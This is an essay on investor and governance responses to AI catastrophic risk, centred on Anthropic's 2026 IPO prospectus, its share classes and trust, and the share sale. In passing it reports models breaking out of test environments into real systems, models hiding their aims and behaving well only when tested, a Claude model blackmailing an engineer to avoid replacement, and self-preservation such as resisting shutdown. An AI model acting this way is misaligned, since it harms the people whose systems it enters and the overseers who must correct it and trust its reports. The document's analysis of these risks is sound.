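Marc Andreessen's investments in OpenAI and xAI are easier to reconcile with his opinions, because he thinks the fear of extinction rests on a basic mistake. In a June 2023 essay, he argued that evolution made living things want to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, so it has no goals of its own and would not decide to kill anyone. He also complained that people who predict a catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis.

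In November 2024, Fortune covered Amodei's response to Andreessen's argument that AI is mathematics and therefore harmless. Amodei said that a brain can also be described as mathematics, and that this does not make a person harmless. Andreessen's description cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, but Amodei's response gives no reason to accept any particular probability of catastrophe.

The recent break-ins bear more directly on Andreessen's claim about control. Marks cites cases in which models from several developers hacked out of test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. A system can do this just by pursuing a task in ways its developers did not foresee, without an evolved will to live. The incidents still fall far short of testing whether AI could kill everyone.

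Tallinn thinks venture investors tend to dismiss the danger because, in their experience, startups almost never do more harm than good, and they are slow to treat AI as an exception. He also thinks someone who doubted this would find it harder to raise a fund. Andreessen also has financial reasons to call AI safe. His investments match his statements, but he would probably make them even if he were privately less certain that AI is safe.

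Investors can oppose regulation and still think AI is powerful. David Sacks, a venture investor and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. But according to Kahn, Sacks also wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". He worries more about one company and the government controlling the technology than about it escaping everyone's control.

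### Shareholder votes on AI risk

Voting for a safety proposal is an easy way for shareholders to express concern, because they can do it without selling any shares. Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon voted on several AI proposals in 2023 and 2024. Such votes are normally advisory, so a company can ignore even a majority.

In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital filed shareholder proposals asking Alphabet and Meta to report every year on misinformation that people create or spread with generative AI, including its risks to public welfare as well as to the companies' finances. Each proposal received roughly 17% of the votes. Alphabet's founders control about half of its votes and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of Meta's, so support among outside shareholders was considerably higher. If the founders and Zuckerberg all voted against the proposals, more than a third of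 the remaining votes at each company were in favour.

At Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, a similar proposal on misinformation won about a fifth of the votes in December 2023. A year later, more than a third of the votes supported a request for a report on how the company obtains and uses data to train its AI. At Amazon, a 2024 proposal for a new board committee to oversee AI won about a tenth of the votes.

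Large funds disagreed. When Apple's shareholders voted in 2024 on a request for a report on its use of AI, Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General supported the proposal, which won 37.5% of the vote. Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in the year to June 2024. A fund with that record would be unlikely to support a proposal on extinction, however probable its managers thought extinction was.

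None of these proposals concerned extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The votes also took place before the break-ins and staff warnings of 2026, so they do not show how the same shareholders would respond to a proposal about those events. They do show that a sizeable minority will ask for information about AI's harm to the public when the harm is familiar and they have almost nothing to lose by asking.

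## How Anthropic's prospectus described the danger to buyers of its shares

Anthropic published the prospectus for its IPO on 26 October 2026. Its risk factors include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies rarely give prospective shareholders such warnings. But Anthropic gave up little by including it, and the passages about extinction that journalists and critics have quoted contain no probability. Buyers could learn more from less famous passages about models that conceal what they are doing and about Anthropic's growing use of those models for its own safety research.

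### What risk factors are for

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky. "Material" roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider them important. The company does not have to estimate how likely each danger is. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator, including the SEC, has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

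Buyers enforce these rules by suing under the Securities Act of 1933. They can claim damages if the company's filing misstated a material fact or left out one it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Someone who bought a share at an offering price of $100 and sold it at $60 could claim up to $40, unless the company showed that something else caused the loss.

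A company may therefore have to pay if it leaves out a danger that later materializes, but it faces little legal risk from warning of something that never happens. Courts also often dismiss complaints about optimistic forecasts that came with specific warnings. So lawyers include nearly every danger they can think of, since one more warning adds only a few lines of text and a small chance of putting off a buyer.

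The protection fails if a company describes a risk as only possible when it has already happened. Alphabet discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' data, but then reported no material change in its risks. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Such cases give Anthropic good reason to mention past failures as well as possible future ones. It writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

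The warning helps protect Anthropic from lawsuits over events less extreme than extinction, which would leave nobody to sue. Such events include an accident that kills thousands of people or a government ban that halves the share price. Leaving the danger out would also have been awkward, because Anthropic's chief executive had discussed it in public for years. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would handle it.

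The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the warning means more in a prospectus than in an interview. Talking about extinction had previously risked little for Anthropic and had helped it stand out from competitors, but managers are legally liable for what they state in a prospectus. That liability is a good reason to trust the facts Anthropic discloses. It is a weaker reason to treat a sentence about what "could" happen as evidence that the company believes it, since a company that privately thought extinction almost impossible could have safely published the same sentence.

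### Who holds the concern

The sentence about existential risk begins "Concerns have been raised". Anthropic attributes these concerns to people "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers" and others in the industry, but does not say in that sentence whether it agrees with them. Hubinger is presumably one of the people "within our organization".

Anthropic also limits the concern to "sufficiently advanced" systems that lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security measures. It applies particularly if the systems are misused, weaponized or replicated, or if they operate with a high degree of autonomy. Read on its own, the sentence describes a danger that a careful company could avoid.

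Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic writes that AI systems are already becoming more autonomous and calls its own safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "incomplete". It also concedes that its models may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic therefore does not promise buyers that it will meet the conditions under which AI would be safe.

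Anthropic is more direct about AI systems acting on their own. It states that "there is a risk" that they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and gives three possible reasons. A system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims people did not intend. Its developers may have specified its objective wrongly, so it does what they asked for but not what they wanted. Or it may act to preserve itself, for instance by resisting shutdown.

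One of the plainest statements of the danger is on page 186, outside the risk factors, which run from page 26 to page 120. Carpenter (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO statement* that Anthropic writes there that misaligned systems could "corrupt institutional decision-making" or do large-scale harm through actions that their users and operators cannot see or understand. Anthropic does not attribute this claim to anyone else.

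### How the wording differs from Amodei's

None of the coverage of the filing reports a company estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which would have been the most newsworthy number in it. Nolan set Amodei's personal estimate beside the warning instead. Anthropic had reason to leave a number out. The rules don't require one, and buyers could have asked what it was based on and sued if Anthropic had withheld evidence that undermined it.

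But without a probability, buyers cannot use the warning to value the shares. "Could" covers both a one-in-four chance, which would justify a much lower price, and a one-in-a-million chance, which would make no noticeable difference.

Amodei's own statements are also more specific about timing than the prospectus, whose passages on existential risk give no comparable deadline. In January he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet.

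The two are closer in tone than these examples suggest. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also urged people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way, and expressed deep faith in humanity's ability to prevail. In the same spirit, Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". That sentence covers people misusing AI but not AI escaping human control, the danger Hubinger and Coxon had warned about.

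### Models that conceal their aims and build their successors

Anthropic also discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It expects that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline as a result". In a September draft of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, Anthropic wrote that a model may behave well only because it realizes it is being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

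Models' ability to recognize safety tests affects how much a buyer should trust any of the company's reassurances. A model can pass a test either because it is safe or because it has recognized the test, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety as models get better at recognizing tests.

Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including its safety research. In a second passage, Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work" or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Carpenter quotes another warning, that a flaw could spread from one version of Claude to the next, "compounding across successive versions" in ways that are hard to detect.

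Suppose a model has a slight tendency to hide its mistakes, and Anthropic uses it to write the tests for its successor. The tests may not check for hidden mistakes, so the successor may have a stronger tendency to hide them, and it may write the next set of tests. Human researchers can stop this by checking the work themselves, but Anthropic acknowledges that its models may eventually act faster than people can review. It adds that it may not notice a major acceleration in its own development until afterwards.

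In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. He also reports Anthropic's claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. On this reading, buyers of the shares are paying for a process that the prospectus lists in its risk factors as a way to lose control.

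Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents therefore look more like failures to contain models doing their assigned tasks than like models pursuing their own aims, although the passage on concealment leaves some doubt.

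When Anthropic describes a danger, it nearly always adds the effect on its business. For instance, it writes that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business". It writes this way because the law requires a prospectus to disclose what could harm the investment. An investor who cared only about the company's financial losses would have written the section in much the same way, but the section is not evidence that Anthropic's managers care only about those losses.

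### What the length shows

Commentators paid almost as much attention to the length of the risk factors section as to its content. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the disclosures unusually exhaustive. Page counts differ slightly depending on what people include.

| Prospectus | Pages of risk factors | Pages in total | Share |
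|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft (The Straits Times) | about 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, October filing (Ortutay) | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX (The Straits Times) | about 38 | 277 | 14% |

Mills counted 69,800 words in the risk factors, more than four times the 15,600 in the 2012 prospectus of Facebook (now Meta). Reading them at an ordinary speed would take nearly five hours.

The length of a company's risk factors is a poor measure of how dangerous its products are. The risk factors of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, run to 50,400 words, though its products are not considered a threat to civilization. A young company with a new technology, unusual share classes and huge contracts has a lot to disclose. Much of Anthropic's section concerns local opposition to data centres, reliance on a few large customers, and computing contracts that it must pay for even if demand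 falls. Carpenter counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the whole document, but that count does not separate harm to people from harm to Anthropic's reputation.

The sentence on existential risk has 61 words, less than a thousandth of the section. Readers can also miss the most important item in a long list, because after three hours of reading about leases and customer contracts they may give the next warning little thought. The section's length does show that Anthropic's lawyers were thorough, and that anyone who later claims they weren't warned will find it hard to win.

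The risk section is long but has gaps. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) compares it with a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam. He finds that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow, as happened to a Polish doctor who had come to depend on an algorithm. None of his examples is a catastrophe, but they show that Anthropic selected risks for their bearing on its shares, so the section can omit a well-documented harm.

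### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX is the best comparison because it owns xAI and Musk has published a probability of catastrophe close to Amodei's. If prospectuses reflected what leaders believe about that risk, the two companies' warnings should be similar.

Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If she is right, SpaceX gave its buyers no comparable warning, despite Musk's estimate of catastrophic risk. SpaceX's warnings about AI include ordinary problems for an internet company, such as laws on privacy, content and safety that could lead to fines or drive users away, and Grok's deliberately irreverent settings, such as a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" one for voice.

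The difference is partly due to the companies' businesses. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so AI takes up only some of its 38 pages, while Anthropic sells only AI. SpaceX's lawyers may also have regarded Musk's remarks as personal opinions that changed between interviews. Anthropic was founded on the idea that AI is dangerous, and its customers, staff and critics would have noticed if its prospectus had left the danger out.

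SpaceX apparently went public without mentioning extinction, which weakens the idea that the law forced Anthropic to mention it. Readers also can't infer a leader's p(doom) from a prospectus, because the two companies' leaders gave similar estimates but their prospectuses were very different. What a company tells buyers of its shares seems to depend more on its reputation than on its chief executive's estimate of the risk.

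### Frank, evasive or beside the point

Mills considers the filing "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become increasingly hard to control. Its disclosures about break-ins and concealment support her view. A company that wanted only legal cover could have been vaguer, especially since business customers also read these documents and might be frightened off.

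But being candid about the dangers may do Anthropic more good than harm if safety attracts customers. Ortutay notes that the company wins business customers by emphasizing safety and presents its IPO as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI systems, although it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear.

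Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and takes extinction risk very seriously, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Mills. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a routine engineering problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". In his view, it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

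Mills and Mowshowitz disagree mainly because Mills compares the filing with other prospectuses, which are far less alarming, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own staff said in September, which was much more alarming. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging whether buyers received the leaders' estimates. Someone who read only the prospectus would know that some people at Anthropic worry about extinction, but not how likely the head of its alignment science work thinks it is.

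His point about the costs of safety matters to shareholders for a different reason. A company willing to give up revenue for safety is worth less to investors who want only profit, so Anthropic had a financial motive to play down that willingness. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. Here the company is making the same argument as an investor who sees no gain in acting alone.

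Another criticism is that a risk factor doesn't commit the company to anything. Anthropic can warn that its models may become impossible to evaluate and still not promise to stop training them if they do. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) adds that Anthropic included the warning because securities law requires it, and that the warning addresses only people who are free not to buy, while everyone else faces the same danger without being asked. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" for everyone else, which would have to set out who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

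The warnings still have some value. They contain facts that outsiders can check, and Anthropic is liable if those facts are false. The same warnings that protect Anthropic from its shareholders could also help someone injured in an AI accident, who could cite them to argue that the company had foreseen the danger. Chakravorti points to a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". However, an injured person could already quote many statements from Amodei's interviews.

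### What an investor could learn from it

Very little in the filing about extinction was new. Amodei's range had been public since 2023, and the staff warnings had been in the news for weeks. Anthropic had also reported in 2025 that a Claude model, placed in a fictional company that was about to replace it, tried to blackmail an engineer. People who had been following the subject probably had little reason to change their minds about the danger on 26 October, so buyers who ignored the warning were not necessarily ignoring new evidence.

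Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was more useful than the prospectus on the safety of current models. It gives graded judgments, while the prospectus relies on "could" and "may". For example, it argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely". It also lists its own weak points, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. One section is Claude's review of the assessment, so readers could already see that Anthropic relied on its model for safety work.

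A buyer who read both documents might reasonably be less worried about today's models than one who read only the prospectus, because risk factors list what could go wrong and omit most of the reasons it might not. Neither document establishes how dangerous later models will be, which is the subject of Amodei's estimate.

The prospectus was more useful for connecting the dangers to the company's finances and plans, because it covered the dependence on Claude, the weakening of safety tests and the commercial need to keep releasing models in one legally binding disclosure. It also disclosed that Anthropic has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure", which limits what buyers could do about these problems.

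The September draft did not say how much Anthropic spends on safety, a figure that would have helped buyers. It described safety work as "resource-intensive" and competing for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff. Earlier that month Anthropic had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and without regular figures investors will not be able to tell whether that percentage rises or falls once the company answers to public shareholders.

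## The control that Anthropic's shareholders agreed to give up

Public shareholders have very little say in how much Anthropic spends on safety, or in most of its other decisions. Its founders hold a majority of the general votes, and a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors. Buyers of the shares therefore accepted that Anthropic might give up profit for safety and that they could not vote to stop it. Their acceptance is only weak evidence that they fear AI, because investors in technology companies often accept founder control and these buyers had no chance to negotiate.

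### The five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
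| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share if its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company.

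The Class F share keeps the founders in control even if they own very little of the company. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with about 2%. Class F would still carry 50.1% of the vote, and issuing new shares does not dilute it. At other companies, founders' supervoting shares usually lose their extra votes when the founder gives them away.

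Founder control has two limits. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The founders lose the Class F votes once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

Outside investors had more power before the IPO. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described a seven-member board on which holders of voting preferred shares, the kind venture funds usually buy, elected one director. Some new share issues also triggered compensation for existing investors unless that director approved the issue. Under the prospectus, outside investors have no board seat of their own.

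Anthropic's founders had never had extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that new supervoting shares were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The plan appeared in the October prospectus, so enough shareholders must have agreed.

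### What the trust can and cannot do

Anthropic created the trust because it thought its status as a public benefit corporation was not enough. That status lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that the status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. The trustees are supposed to provide the missing accountability.

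Early investors knew that the trust would become powerful. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust influences the company by choosing directors and giving advice. It also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so it has time to raise objections with its directors.

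Even the trust's control of the board is incomplete. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and shareholders in general, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control this committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee to be independent, but it exempts companies in which a single holder controls the election of directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

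The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. None of the four is an AI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Trustees elect their own successors, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who called this dependence on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

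### If the directors held back a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has a model that would earn billions, but tests suggest that it conceals its aims. Four of the seven directors vote to hold it back. Frazier had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus that leaves such decisions to the board. But under Delaware law the board directs the company's business and can dismiss a chief executive who ignores it. The missing rule matters more earlier, because managers might release a model before the directors know there is anything to decide.

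If the founders supported the delay, outside shareholders who objected would lose a vote on it by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if all of them voted. If the founders were deadlocked and 70% of the public's votes went to new directors, 70% of the Class F votes would too, and the outsiders would win, but they would replace only three of the seven directors.

If the founders objected, they could replace the same three directors. The trust's three directors would stay, so the decision would depend on the seventh director. The founders can block a candidate they distrust, but they can't install one the trust hasn't nominated.

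If the board votes to release the model and the trust objects, the trust can replace its own three directors with people who will vote against the release. But it will still lose by four votes to three if the seventh director sides with the founders' three directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

A vacancy on the board can also change who wins a vote. In early October one of the trust's seats was empty, and loops noted that the rules then in force normally let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie. While the seat was empty, he and two allies could have defeated the trust's three directors.

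According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support and without the trustees' consent. The employees' Class E shares do not give them a vote on individual models. Popular AI says the shares carry a vote on specified protections, while Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes them as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. An override would therefore probably mean changing the rules that protect the trust, after which the founders could get the board they wanted.

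It is hard to predict which side the employees would take. Several have publicly warned about extinction, but employees own shares that would gain value from the release. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* that former Anthropic employees told her staff feel unable to question the company's official position. If so, the employees' vote is a weak check on the founders.

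### Who can sue

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public interest, and only shareholders can bring such a suit. Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company between them. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion, so going public lowered the threshold almost ten-thousandfold. A small fund or a group of savers who combine their holdings can now meet it.

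Winning would be much harder, because a court will uphold the directors' balancing decision if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome and chose something that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors who held back a model because of worrying test results would almost certainly meet these conditions.

Under the same rule, a shareholder who feared a catastrophe could sue over the release of a dangerous model, a power that people who refuse to buy the shares don't have. But the directors would again need only a defensible reason for the release, such as the danger of leaving the lead to less careful rivals. Members of the public cannot enforce the balance, although anyone the model injured could still sue for damages.

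### Whether the structure protects the mission

Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the case for the structure. He argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. At Anthropic, a bidder would also have to win over the founders.

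Some protection will remain after the founders leave. KSL reports that the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once the Class F share is gone, so a hostile buyer could replace only some of the directors each year. If someone who did not support the mission ever gained control of the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

These provisions can be interpreted in many ways. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than profit, and she doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about it. She also wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead Anthropic to relax its safeguards.

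Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could cite this purpose to justify holding back a dangerous model or releasing one quickly to stay ahead of rivals. According to Olson, Amodei believes that building superintelligent systems quickly is the only way to get ahead of the "least cautious actors". The structure therefore protects the founders' judgment about safety, which will not always favour caution.

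Olson's main criticism is that Anthropic "seems to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say". She thinks Amodei's conviction has served the company well but could come to hurt it, because someone who is repeatedly right may conclude that he should always hold his ground. Her examples are mostly commercial, such as buying computing power too late and setting rigid rules on keeping customers' data. Investors would want influence over such decisions whatever they thought about extinction. But the founders cannot easily grant that influence without also granting influence over safety, because the same directors oversee both.

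Public scrutiny may influence Anthropic in some ways that shareholder votes cannot. Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose much more as a listed company, partly because investors will keep asking questions and the company will want their trust.

### Whether the terms lowered the price

An investor who expected safety to reduce profits should have offered less for the shares, but the discount could easily be too small to see. If there is a 10% chance that the directors will one day reduce the company's value by 20% by holding back models, the shares should be 2% cheaper. Olson reported that Anthropic's expected valuation fell 35% within weeks, from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. She did not attribute the drop to the share classes, and technology shares had been falling too.

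PitchBook (2026) had considered governance a financial risk before the filing. It scored governance at 8.0 but thought the prospectus could move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. One of its open questions was whether the Amodeis would get control through a second class of shares. The range left more room for bad news than good, but it doesn't show how much less an investor should pay.

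Evidence from other companies is ambiguous. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Buyers may have paid too little at first because they disliked the terms. Or the most promising companies may have been able to insist on founder control and then done better than expected.

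*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that among American companies with two classes of share, the further insiders' share of the votes exceeded their financial stake, the less the company was worth. At Anthropic that gap is about 40 percentage points, and it would grow to 48 if the founders gave away 80% of their shares. But a large gap usually worries investors because insiders might enrich themselves at the company's expense, which is a different risk from a delay for safety reasons.

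The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's is an example of how much a board that protects a mission might cost shareholders. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and left it an independent board to protect its social mission. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months and that seven American states sold almost $1 billion of its securities. The legal scholar Jesse Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" because the board could do great damage and Unilever could not easily remove it. The boycott probably caused only part of the loss, since Unilever also warned that week that rising costs would hurt its profit margins.

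### What investors' acceptance shows

Investors often accept founder control at technology companies, so their accepting it at Anthropic doesn't reveal much about their views on AI. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, according to Ritter's data. Zuckerberg alone has a larger share of the votes at Meta than Anthropic's seven founders together have at Anthropic.

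The trust is more unusual than Zuckerberg's control of Meta, because he loses billions of dollars if he damages the company, while Anthropic's trustees lose nothing if its shares fall. Investors who let the trustees choose most of the directors may believe AI is dangerous and want someone to have the power to stop its development. They may also have a purely financial reason, because a serious accident could cost them far more than a delayed release.

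Other buyers may expect the directors never to use this power. By October, the trust had elected three directors: the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Investors could reasonably expect them to care about revenue. The founders also have a lot to lose from a delay, at least until they give most of that wealth away, because each founder's shares are worth about $18 billion at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

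Many investors had little choice. Anyone who wanted Anthropic shares had to take Class A on the terms offered, and index funds have to buy whatever joins their index. Existing shareholders could have voted against the founders' new powers in September, but that would have risked delaying the IPO, their best opportunity to sell.

Asking for stronger safety terms would be better evidence of concern than accepting the founders' terms. The clearest example is still Tallinn, who wanted an AI safety researcher on Anthropic's board when he invested in 2021. During the IPO, the SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged prospective investors to be cautious and asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale. A delay would have given investors more time to examine the terms, but would not in itself have changed them.

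## Anthropic's share sale and its later training delay

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 IPO, more than any company before it. It went ahead despite objections from safety campaigners, a senator and a prominent venture investor. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Its shares rose 16% that day, but too much else happened around the same time to conclude that investors welcomed the delay. The delay is only moderate evidence that Anthropic means its warnings, because it probably cost the company little.

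### The offer price and the first weeks of trading

Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion. It planned to sell shares in its IPO for $70 to $78 each, but on 18 November it set the price at $83. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), which cites press reports that strong demand had pushed the price up. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, according to Direct Message News, which cites the company's SEC filing. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

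Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. The shares fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price and 13% below the opening price. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.3% that day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026)). Anthropic could have raised almost $14 billion more if it had sold its shares at the closing price.

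Reports of Anthropic's value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because journalists count the shares in two ways. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion, which fits a count of existing shares. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, gives $1.76 trillion for the same closing price, which fits a "fully diluted" count that adds shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees.

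The table shows both values, assuming about 13.2 billion existing shares and about 18.1 billion fully diluted shares. The first figure is implied by the market value in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.85% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), and the second by the $1.5 trillion valuation.

| Date | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
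| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| Following week, lowest price | $73.85 | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | $1.21 trillion | $1.66 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.40 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, highest price | $123.18 | $1.63 trillion | $2.23 trillion |

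The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a drop after the first day from more than $2 trillion to a little over $1 trillion. This overstates the fall because the first figure matches the fully diluted share count and the second matches the existing shares. The share price fell by about a third between the opening trade and its low.

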